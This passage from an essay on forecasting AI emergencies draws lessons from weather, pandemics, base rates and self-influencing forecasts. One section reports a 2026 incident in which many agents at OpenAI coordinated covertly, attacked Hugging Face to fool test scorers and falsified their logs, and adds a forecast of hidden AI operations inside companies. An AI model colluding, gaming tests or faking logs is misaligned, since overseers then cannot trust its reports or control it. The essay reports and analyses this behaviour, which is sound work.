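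Superforecasters' reputation also rests on a different type of question. Many earned it in a US government tournament between 2011 and 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose geopolitical questions, mostly looking less than a year ahead, for which reasonable forecasts fell between 10% and 90%. These questions were well suited to measuring skill quickly, but they provide little evidence of whether someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

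Weather services use the same model to forecast drizzle and hurricanes, so fixing an error in how it handles moisture can improve both forecasts. No shared model links benchmark scores to AI emergencies. An AI-assisted biological attack requires a capable AI model, someone who wants to use it for an attack, safeguards that fail, and success in the laboratory without anyone stopping the attacker. Benchmark forecasts cover only the AI model's capability. If two analysts agree about capability but their estimates of the combined probability of the remaining steps differ a hundredfold, their estimates of the probability of an attack will also differ a hundredfold.

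The panel's forecast of a smaller disaster shows how slowly direct evidence would arrive. In mid-2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 15% by 2031, or about 3% a year. Rejecting a steady 3% annual chance would take about a century without such an event. Even if no such event had happened by 2050, the experts could fairly point out that they had given that result a 38% chance.

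The wording of such questions also matters. The panel also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey ended, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling followed the question's wording, but an official who wanted to know when governments would start to intervene would have learned more from the order than from the score.

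Scored forecasts are most useful to planners for deciding when to start preparing. Forecasters have repeatedly expected capabilities that matter in an emergency, including cybersecurity in 2025, to arrive later than they did. An agency that knows this can start work earlier than the median forecast would suggest. The median participant in the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its weapons category to "high" that year. A health agency that waited for the forecast to pass 50% would have started preparing after the capability had arrived.

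## New kinds of event and the limits of past cases

Forecasters can partly make up for a short record if they know how an event comes about, as asteroid researchers do for impacts that nobody has seen. How far this works for AI depends on what would be new about the emergency. People use "unprecedented" for a familiar event of record size, for a new agent that works by a familiar mechanism, and for a mechanism that is itself new. Forecasters can still use most of what they know when only the size is new, but almost none of it when the mechanism is new.

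### Storms, viruses and new mechanisms

A magnetic storm begins when the Sun throws out a burst of charged gas, which reaches the Earth a couple of days later and disturbs its magnetic field. The disturbance drives electric currents through the ground, which can enter power grids and damage transformers. In March 1989 a storm brought down Quebec's power system. A storm of that size comes about every 44 years, according to Jeffrey Love of the US Geological Survey, who spoke at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). The larger storms of 1859 and 1921 look like once-in-500-years events, yet they were only 62 years apart. That may be luck, because even if the 500-year figure is right, there was about a 28% chance of another such storm in the 160-odd years after 1859. We therefore can't tell from the record how rare these storms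 are.

Love's team can still estimate where a record storm would do the most damage. They calculate the electric field in each place from the magnetic field changes that observatories record and measurements of how well the ground conducts electricity. For the 1989 storm, the calculated fields were 100 to 1,000 times stronger in the upper Midwest and along the Eastern Seaboard than in Michigan or most of the West, and the strong fields coincided with reported grid problems. The rock under the grid will be the same in the next storm, however large it is. The consequences are harder to predict because people depend on electricity far more than they did in 1921.

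Epidemiologists lose more of the guidance that past cases provide when a new virus appears. They know that it must spread through the air, by touch, in food or water, through insects, or through blood or sex, and they have transmission models for all of these, but they don't know what numbers to put into the models. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, puts the share of patients who died in past outbreaks of respiratory disease at between about 0.01% (swine flu in 2009) and 34% (the coronavirus MERS). Infection without symptoms was widespread in COVID-19 but not in SARS, a closely related disease.

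Epidemiologists at least know which numbers they need, and early cases can supply them. Some years before COVID-19, the UK government's chief scientific adviser commissioned a list of the questions officials would have to answer about a new disease, with sources of data for each. His successor told the inquiry that when the pandemic came, the data were too sparse and the government was "flying more blind" than anyone would wish. Officials also needed systems to collect the data.

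If the mechanism is new, forecasters have no equations and no list of quantities to measure. They can extend trends and look for analogies.

Wasil and colleagues' three scenarios differ in how new their mechanisms are. A foreign state's theft of a model's weights would be espionage, which security services know well. In a biological attack planned with an AI system's help, the pathogen might be new, but it would spread by a known route, and epidemiologists could model it after its release. They would have no comparable model of the attacker. Nestor Alfonzo Santamaria of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) told the National Academies workshop that governments have complex mathematical models for natural events but lack models for many threats involving malicious intent. The objection from novelty is strongest for an AI system that escaped human control, because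 that would come closest to a new mechanism.

### The UK's influenza plan

COVID-19 was a new agent with a familiar mechanism. The British government had prepared for a pandemic for years, and influenza topped its risk assessments from 2005 until just before COVID-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that a pandemic had a 3% chance of occurring in any year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and that a reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people in the UK.

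Three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely, since they are compatible with a true chance from about 0.6% to 9% a year. The count also depends on which events the analyst includes. Hallett's table of major epidemics lists a fourth influenza outbreak, in 1977, which killed about 700,000 people worldwide, and HIV, which has killed about 40 million. It also leaves open whether the 1889 pandemic was influenza or a coronavirus.

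The larger mistake was in the scenarios. In 2019 the government's planners had two for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people in the UK, and the other was an outbreak of any other new disease, which would kill 200. They took the second figure from the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, although their expert committee had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond an outbreak of that kind. By June 2023, the official count of UK deaths involving COVID-19 was more than 225,000, over a thousand times the planners' figure for a new disease. Some witnesses told the inquiry that nobody could have foreseen such an event. Hallett rejects this because SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could cause severe outbreaks.

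Planners assumed that basic contact tracing would bring a disease like SARS under control, and that almost nothing would stop influenza from spreading. The government's pandemic strategy, written in 2011 and never updated, aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks. So when officials wanted contact tracing on the scale of a pandemic in 2020, nobody had prepared it.

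*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to asymptomatic transmission, which it says the influenza preparations did not anticipate. This explanation fits the SARS scenario better than the influenza one, because asymptomatic infection was widespread in all the 20th-century influenza pandemics, according to Hallett's table.

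Hancock told the inquiry that preparing for influenza rather than a coronavirus was a smaller error than the doctrine of dealing with a disaster instead of preventing it. He had been responsible for the strategy for about eighteen months before the pandemic, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited. But Jeremy Hunt, his predecessor, agreed with him, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed, adding that a government also needs a plan for when prevention fails. When COVID-19 arrived, the government abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown, for which it had no guidelines.

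The officials were right that a respiratory pandemic was likely enough to prepare for, and roughly right about the scale of the danger. But they wrongly assumed that the next pandemic would be like influenza or SARS, and they misjudged what anyone could do about it. A better estimate of the 3% would not have corrected these mistakes. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the risk assessments, said that it lacked the staff to work through many scenarios. Anyone planning for AI emergencies will have the same difficulty.

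Mengesha and colleagues report that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below about 1 in 100,000. Some forecasts for AI are far above that threshold, but applying it requires an estimate of likelihood, and there is no agreed way to make one for an event with no past cases.

### The reference-class problem

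The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of a single event, we must first place it in a suitable class of events. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) discusses the philosopher Alan Hájek's example of whether John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to 61. Englishmen, 50-year-olds and people with tuberculosis have different survival rates, and Smith belongs to all three groups. An insurer with enough records could look up people who match him in every respect, but the problem is worse for an event that has happened only once or, as *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) adds, can happen only once.

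In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff uses past frequencies to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities that exceed people's, will cause human extinction by 2070. Extinction is far more extreme than most AI emergencies, but the example shows how much an estimate depends on the choice of reference class.

An analyst could group AGI with other dangers that people have plausibly named as threats to human survival, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological warfare. The average estimate for these is about 0.005% over fifty years. She could instead compare AGI to a newly arrived species much more intelligent than the others, and ask what share of existing species such newcomers have driven to extinction. The average is 6.7%, based mostly on evidence about humans. Or she could treat AGI as one more invention that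 seemed threatening when it appeared, which gives 3.9%.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats to human survival | 0 | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | 0.056% |
| Species lost to a more intelligent newcomer | 0 | 6.69% | 0.524% | 67% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 3.94% | 2.78% | 6.33% |

Each choice is defensible, and the averages differ by a factor of more than 1,200. For the intelligent newcomer, replacing the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which is less affected by a few large values, cuts the estimate by a factor of nearly 13.

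The figure for inventions, which looks the most solid, is based on no observed human extinctions. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption that is equivalent to having seen one invention and half an extinction. After n further inventions and no extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is 0.5 divided by n + 1. Listing 81 threatening inventions gives 0.61%, and listing seven gives 6.25%, very close to the two ends of his range. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how many inventions seemed threatening, which is a matter of opinion. Another common starting assumption, that every probability is equally likely, would nearly double both figures.

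The comparison with intelligent species also depends on which cases an analyst chooses. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a study by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, reports that about 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, largely because of humans, while a few percent of all species were lost over the past 500 years. Steinhardt explains that losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, and among the worst in Australia and the Americas, where humans were newcomers. Analysts who expect people to adapt to AI as it develops will think of Africa, while those who expect AI to arrive suddenly will think of Australia, so their theories of AI shape the choice of cases that was supposed to test those theories.

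Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports Hájek's view that practically every interpretation of probability faces some version of it, so analysts cannot avoid it by calling their number a degree of belief. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that it is not a problem. This argument has some merit, since "6.7%, given that AGI is like an intelligent species" doesn't contradict "0.005%, given that it is like an asteroid". But an official with one budget has to act on one of these figures or some mixture of them, and the figures don't show how to weight the mixture.

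### The case for starting from base rates

Freitas-Groff acknowledges the objection that people on each side of an argument will simply cite the reference classes they favour, which he calls "reference-class tennis". He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results indicates a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows what a person must believe to reach a given estimate. For example, someone who gives a high probability of extinction has to rely on the comparison with humans and other species. Few of his classes support a probability of doom above 50%. He also cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than those based on the details of the case at hand.

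He admits that his document is rough. In the class for current AI systems, which the table above omits, the geometric mean is larger than the highest estimate, which is impossible if both come from the same set of estimates. His general argument still holds despite such errors, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimals.

Steinhardt uses base rates differently, to find out what is new about a danger. He counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which is a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year, which implies roughly a 5% chance in 25 years. All the events were wars, famines or epidemics. People have developed many technologies and none has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale, so he concludes that AI being a new technology should not by itself raise the estimate much. Justifying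 a higher estimate requires showing that AI shares features with the things that did kill on that scale. Steinhardt thinks it does, since AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly and coordinate, as pathogens or organised groups of people do.

This is useful discipline for an argument, but it doesn't produce a probability for AI. To get one from the 5%, an analyst would have to decide how much AI adds to the historical rate, with no past cases to calculate it from. She also can't scale the figures down to smaller emergencies. Among the largest catastrophes, an event ten times smaller is about ten times more frequent. If that pattern held for smaller events, those that kill 0.1% of humanity would occur about once every five years, but Steinhardt finds fewer than one a decade. He suspects that missing records also distort the trend over time.

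*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough probabilities by comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested judgements when doing nothing is itself a choice. It is right about the need to decide, but the engineers had more than analogy to go on because they were judging a physical component that they could inspect and test.

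An analyst can also base an estimate on an argument instead of a class of similar cases. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists premises that would together lead to catastrophe and assigns probabilities to them. In May 2022 he put the overall chance by 2070 above 10%. He counts permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so his outcome is broader than Freitas-Groff's. Carlsmith warns that the result may depend too much on the number of premises. If an analyst is reluctant to go above 80% for any premise and gives each one 80%, six premises yield 26% and ten yield 11%, even if the longer list only splits the same story into smaller steps. He also tried to adjust for doubts from the "outside view", meaning judgment by similar cases, but he calls this adjustment hazy.

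Base rates are therefore most useful for checking overconfidence. They are a good reason to question an estimate of a 90% chance of extinction, or a claim that the risk is zero. But a health or security agency cannot use them to decide whether to prepare for a 0.1% risk or a 5% one, which is the disagreement planners face.

### Trends as a substitute for laws

AI researchers have nothing comparable to the equations that weather services use. They can take a measurement that has risen over time and extend the trend to estimate its later values. The 2025 survey showed that informed people can do this well for some benchmarks, but no theory explains how long the rise must continue.

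In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, an international panel of experts considers it plausible that AI progress before 2030 "could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. The report draws on the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), which sets out four scenarios that the OECD considers plausible. According to a summary by another law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, systems stay unreliable and gain little ability if progress stalls. If it slows, they become useful assistants that still struggle to learn and act independently. If it continues, they do professional tasks with a high degree of autonomy. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at remote work and pursue broad goals on their own.

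A government would need very different preparations at the two ends of this range. Later evidence has narrowed the range a little. The length of task that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, roughly doubled in the spring of 2026, which is evidence against a plateau at the level of early 2026, but not against one in 2028. Meteorologists also publish wide ranges, but they can assume that the equations describing the atmosphere will continue to hold.

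Even a perfect forecast of the trend would leave out most of what an emergency planner needs to know. METR's measure does not show whether a system that can work for three hours will spend that time on the task or on finding a way to cheat. Tests of behaviour don't fully answer that question. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the safety report warns that evaluations before release do not always predict what systems do in the real world.

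### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows this gap between ability and behaviour. According to METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR and two other outside investigators spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Cotra already expected AI systems to become more capable very quickly, but she wrote afterwards that her initial picture of the incident had been fundamentally wrong, and she listed five surprises.

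Hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked together. She had assumed that a few broke out separately, or that one had created several helpers. The agents had also set up message boards, though when she read that they were leaving notes for one another, she suspected a garbled account of something routine. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the program that scored their test, not for the answers, as she had thought. She also hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to go to great lengths to falsify the logs of their actions.

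Her expectations were reasonable given the earlier cases. Six months before, the typical public example of such cheating was a single agent that edited a test so that it would pass, or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see. Routine monitoring could have caught every incident in METR's catalogue. An analyst who used those incidents as a reference class would have predicted more, and perhaps more skilful, cheating by individual agents, but would have had no reason to estimate the likelihood of large-scale cooperation between them.

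Cotra was guessing what had already happened from the few details OpenAI had published, and she described her guesses afterwards, so her surprise is not strictly a failed forecast. Others might say the behaviour was predictable in outline, because an agent that tries hard enough to pass a test will find communication and concealment useful. That explains why agents might hide what they do, but not when they would start or how many would join in. It also does not easily explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something.

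Cotra has since written that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought that agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. She bases this forecast on the size of the jump between the earlier cases and July, but one jump is very little evidence for predicting the next, and "halfway" assumes a scale that nobody has measured. The forecast would also be hard to verify even if she is right, because agents that succeeded would be hiding the evidence.

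## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A storm warning can change who gets hurt, because people can leave the coast or stay indoors, but it doesn't change the storm. As the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski notes in *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the chance of rain either. But if officials forecast a large wave of infections and people stay home in response, the wave will be smaller than forecast. Researchers call this forecast feedback. Cotra's forecast about hidden AI agents could fail in the same way if an AI company read it and improved its monitoring.

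*Epidemic forecasting is messier than weather forecasting* identifies human behaviour as one of the differences between the two fields, and more sensors wouldn't remove it. Epidemiologists also had little practice predicting people's reactions before COVID-19. According to *Epidemic tracking and forecasting*, modellers in the US government's earlier forecasting exercises concentrated on the pathogen and gave human behaviour a secondary role, if any. Most of that practice was on seasonal influenza, which, as Kucharski notes, rarely leads governments to take drastic measures mid-outbreak. Forecasters could therefore become good at predicting influenza without learning to predict how a government would react.

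### An epidemic that responds to its forecast

Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, added forecast feedback to a standard epidemic model. The model divides a population into people who can catch the disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered or died. The rate of contact between people is normally fixed, but Record and Pershing let it fall as the danger rose and varied how quickly people adjusted.

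In one version of the model, people reacted to the current number of infections, and a quick reaction made the peak about 8% lower than with no reaction. In another version, they reacted to a forecast of the peak, which the model kept updating, and the peak was about 12% lower. A reaction that took about ten units of the model's time was too slow to help when people watched current infections, but it achieved most of the benefit when they followed the forecast.

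Record and Pershing then multiplied the forecast by factors between 0.4 and 1.6 to make it wrong. When the forecast was too high, people cut their contacts more and the peak fell further. When it was too low, they relaxed and the peak rose. If people reacted very slowly, the errors made little difference.

The percentages depend on the model's settings, although Record and Pershing found the same pattern with other settings. Reacting always helps in this model because they assumed that people reduce contact when the forecast gets worse. They ask whether a forecaster should exaggerate if that would save lives, and note that people's trust depends on a series of forecasts. Their model can't be used to answer this question because it leaves out both the harm from restrictions and the loss of trust after an exaggerated warning.

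*Epidemic Forecast Follies*, by Krapivsky and Redner, models a society that tightens restrictions while each infected person infects more than one other on average, and relaxes them when that average drops below one. The effect of each change is partly random. Starting from a single case, the epidemic most often infects about 300,000 people, but the total typically ranges from 10,000 to 100 million. Part of this range comes from small early differences that compound. Even when the society only ever tightens restrictions, totals run from a few thousand to more than ten million. Krapivsky and Redner say that their model has little connection to the actual processes of an epidemic, so it is weak evidence of how much feedback matters in practice.

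### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that a forecaster might be able to choose a number that would come true after people reacted to it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year in a paper on election forecasts.

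Suppose people take more precautions when the forecast is higher, so that next month's cases will equal 100,000 minus half the published forecast. If the forecaster publishes 100,000, there will be only 50,000 cases. If she publishes 50,000, there will be 75,000. To be right, she needs a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that matches the number of cases after people respond to it. That forecast F satisfies F = 100,000 − F/2, so it is about 66,700.

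Now suppose officials close schools only if the forecast is 60,000 cases or more. There will be 20,000 cases if they close the schools and 90,000 if they don't. No single-number forecast can be correct, because any forecast below 60,000 leads to 90,000 cases and any forecast of 60,000 or more leads to 20,000.

The two cases differ in whether the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast changes. When people take precautions gradually, a forecast of zero is 100,000 too low and a forecast of 100,000 is 50,000 too high. The error changes smoothly between them, so some forecast in between must be correct. With the school closures, a forecast just under 60,000 is 30,000 too low and a forecast of 60,000 is 40,000 too high, so the error skips zero. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a self-consistent forecast must exist if the outcome is bounded and varies continuously with the forecast (Hardt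 and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

Forecasts that change people's behavior may cause more trouble in AI emergencies than in epidemics. In an epidemic, millions of people each decide how careful to be, so their combined response to a forecast may be fairly smooth. But an AI company either withdraws a model or leaves it available, and a few such decisions could determine the course of an emergency.

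To find a self-consistent forecast, if one exists, the forecaster must know how people will respond, including how much they will believe her, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If people in the gradual example respond only half as strongly as she thinks, her forecast of 66,700 will lead to about 83,300 cases, whereas a forecast of 80,000 would have been correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

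### Learning from repeated forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they predict. A model is performatively stable if no other available model would better fit the data that result from using it.

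An organisation can look for a stable model by retraining, which means repeatedly using a model, collecting the new data and fitting the model again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this works if small changes to the model have a small enough effect on the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions doesn't hold.

In the gradual epidemic example, if the forecaster always publishes the previous month's result, her forecasts will be 100,000, then 50,000, 75,000, 62,500 and 68,750, and their distance from the self-consistent forecast of 66,700 halves each time. But if people respond twice as strongly, so that cases equal 100,000 minus the whole forecast, a forecast of 60,000 leads to 40,000 cases, and a forecast of 40,000 leads to 60,000. Her forecasts then alternate between these two numbers forever and never reach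 the self-consistent forecast of 50,000.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a modified form of retraining can stabilize even when a model's influence is very strong, provided that the data contain a stable signal. This result is useful for a bank or an online platform, which can make predictions and observe responses many times, but an AI emergency might allow only one round of prediction and response.

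Forecasters can partly get around sudden jumps, such as the one caused by the school closures, by choosing their forecasts partly at random. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that, given enough data, a forecaster who does this can meet a strong standard of calibration however people respond. In the school example, she could publish 60,000 three times out of seven and a number just below it four times out of seven. Cases would then average 60,000, matching her forecasts. But each forecast would be wrong by 30,000 or 40,000, and anyone who rounded it couldn't tell whether to expect 20,000 cases or 90,000. Perdomo warns more generally that a forecast can pass demanding calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

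### Warnings that look like false alarms

Forecast feedback also undermines the scoring that weather services rely on. Suppose nine of ten towns would run out of hospital beds if they did nothing, and a health agency warns all ten that they have a 90% chance of running out. All ten act on the warning and none runs out. The agency's Brier score is 0.81, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A rival forecaster who gave every town a 10% chance scores 0.01, although nine towns would have run out of beds if they had trusted that forecast and done nothing. Hurricane forecasters don't have this problem, because evacuating people doesn't change whether the hurricane arrives.

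When a forecast affects the outcome, a forecaster can sometimes improve her expected Brier score by exaggerating. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% matches the chance it produces and has an expected score of 0.1875. If the forecaster says 83% instead, the true chance rises only to about 77%, but her expected score improves to about 0.183 (lower is better) because the higher chance of heads makes the outcome easier to predict.

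The incentive is more harmful in the school example. If the forecast is just below 60,000, the schools stay open and there are 90,000 cases, so the forecast is off by about 30,000. If the forecast is 60,000, the schools close and there are only 20,000 cases, but the forecast is off by 40,000. An agency that pays its forecaster for accuracy would therefore pay her more for the forecast that keeps the schools open.

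Record and Pershing conclude that accuracy should be only one part of how we judge a forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, similarly separates accuracy from the goal of bringing about an outcome, such as preventing the illness that a doctor predicts. This is sensible, but it gives alarmists an excuse, because they can claim to have prevented any disaster they predicted that doesn't happen.

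Checking such a claim requires evidence other than the outcome. Investigators could compare towns that acted with similar towns that didn't. For AI, they could test whether a model had a dangerous capability before its developer restricted it. Finding one would confirm that the warning had a basis, but not that a disaster would have followed.

### What projections solve

A forecaster can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing projections. In the school example, she can project 90,000 cases if schools stay open and 20,000 if they close. Both projections are correct, even though any single forecast of the number of cases would be wrong.

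Kucharski compares projections to the odds a poker player calculates before deciding whether to stay in a hand. If the odds are bad and she folds, losing no money doesn't make the calculation wrong. He contributed to about forty reports for the British government's COVID-19 modelling group, and hardly any contained a forecast. He also warns that it is circular to predict that an epidemic won't get out of control because people surely won't let it. If officials relax when they hear this, they won't take the action the prediction depended on.

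According to Record and Pershing, the United States and the United Kingdom took significant national action only after signs of the epidemic were widespread and Imperial College had published projections of millions of deaths without social distancing. The epidemic then departed from the worst-case projections. The eventual death toll couldn't show whether those projections were right or wrong, because they described what would happen without the measures that governments went on to take. Even so, critics often treat projections as failed forecasts.

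*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) shows how much of a large set of projections can go untested. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the hub published 14 rounds of projections, typically with four scenarios each. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant made them unrealistic. Howerton and colleagues judged that only 31% of the projected weeks, across all the scenarios, were close enough to reality to test the models' calibration.

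In those weeks, the combined projection's 95% ranges contained the true figures for cases, hospital admissions and deaths about 80% of the time. It performed better than an assumption of no change on all three measures, but predicted only 24% of increases. Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check assumptions about social distancing and similar measures. They also did not test the projected difference between intervening and not intervening. They acknowledge that this difference matters most to someone deciding whether to intervene, but it can't be observed directly because only one of the two can happen in the same place at the same time.

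Modellers can also try to include people's reactions in the forecast. UConn Today's *Human Behavior is Key to Building a Better Long-term COVID Forecast* reports research in which doing so improved long-term predictions. Researchers could study reactions over several waves of COVID-19, but for AI emergencies they would have to begin with the few reactions on record.

### Documented reactions to AI forecasts

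Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario about superhuman AI, aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation. They also hope that it will start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. They wrote one ending in which developers race and another in which they slow down. If the scenario persuaded developers to slow down earlier than it describes, it would succeed in influencing them but become less accurate as a forecast.

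The best public evidence that a forecast influenced a decision is usually the reasons decision-makers give, since a decision can follow a forecast without being influenced by it. Several American officials have given a predicted defeat by China as a reason to move faster on AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* collects examples. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was riskier than deploying imperfectly aligned AI, and ordered the military to integrate AI into various systems. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan made winning the race its main goal and called for removing barriers to development.

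The officials used the prediction to justify their decisions, but these statements don't prove that they would have chosen a slower course without it. They may have wanted lighter regulation anyway. AI companies had promoted the same prediction, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes, and some stood to gain government contracts or looser rules from it.

The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026, and that US intelligence agencies published an assessment on 18 March that China aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The published assessment can't have caused the strategy, which came first, although officials may have seen similar intelligence earlier.

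Warnings about AI have had some documented effects. In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded to the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want the government to define thresholds at which automated AI research would be likely to pose severe risks. If AI crossed one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. But they aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, and they also recommend extending America's lead over China. The letter clearly influenced their proposals, but this doesn't show that it slowed anyone down.

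A clearer case of one developer responding to another came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its progress. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to match the commitment. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) presents a panel of its experts' assessments of these promises. Altman's response is evidence that a warning can change what a rival promises, but letting in evaluators doesn't in itself slow development.

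Other links between warnings and policy are conjecture. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports both that Anthropic had called for an option to slow or pause AI development and that President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models, but it doesn't report that Anthropic's warning led to the order.

The idea that forecasts of a race help to cause it is also conjecture, though plausible. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a busy road, from people who do the same, such as depositors joining a bank run. If AI developers behave like the depositors, a believable forecast that their rivals will speed up could make all of them speed up. A warning that frightens them into cooperating could instead slow them down. An epidemiologist can expect an alarming forecast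 to make most people more careful, but someone forecasting an AI emergency may not know whether the forecast will make developers slow down or speed up.

Agreeing on thresholds in advance would remove some of this uncertainty. If a government committed to act when a measured capability passed a certain level, forecasters would no longer have to guess how officials would respond to a published number. The government would still need reliable measurements, and many would have to come from the companies whose research it might restrict.

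## Developers and states that withhold or shape information

A company that expects a measurement to trigger restrictions on its research has a reason to report it late or leave it out. Weather forecasters rarely depend on anyone who wants the forecast to be wrong. Epidemic forecasters sometimes do, and people forecasting AI emergencies would get most of their data from companies and governments that could lose a lot by sharing it.

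A forecaster's data can be inadequate in several ways. They are missing if nobody recorded an event, and late if somebody recorded it but took too long to share it. They are selective if the holder shares only true reports but leaves out inconvenient ones, and deceptive if the holder knowingly reports something false.

Epidemiologists can often correct for late data. If hospitals usually report 60% of deaths within a week, and an agency has 120 reports for last week, the true figure is probably near 200. This works only while the delay stays the same. If an official holds reports back because they are alarming, the agency will underestimate most when the danger is greatest. A forecaster can widen her range to account for missing data, but selective data are harder to handle because each extra report makes her more confident in an estimate that remains biased.

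Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company missed incidents or withheld them. A company that publishes ten incidents may have had only ten, or it may have had a hundred and missed or withheld the other ninety.

### What China reported about SARS and COVID-19

SARS began in Guangdong, China, in November 2002. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang explains in *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004) that Chinese rules made an outbreak a state secret until the health ministry announced it. In late January an expert report on the new disease reached the provincial health bureau marked "top secret", and for about three days nobody authorized to open it was available.

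On 10 February 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) received an email about a strange disease in Guangdong. The next day the Chinese government reported 305 cases and five deaths there. Later that month an infected doctor from the province stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

Officials in Beijing gave false reassurance as well as late figures. On 3 April the health minister said that SARS was under control and that the city had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that a single military hospital had 60 SARS patients and that seven had died. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the city's mayor, and raised Beijing's count from 37 cases to 339. Part of the gap arose because military hospitals didn't report to the city's health authorities, so the official count was missing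 some cases before anyone decided what to announce.

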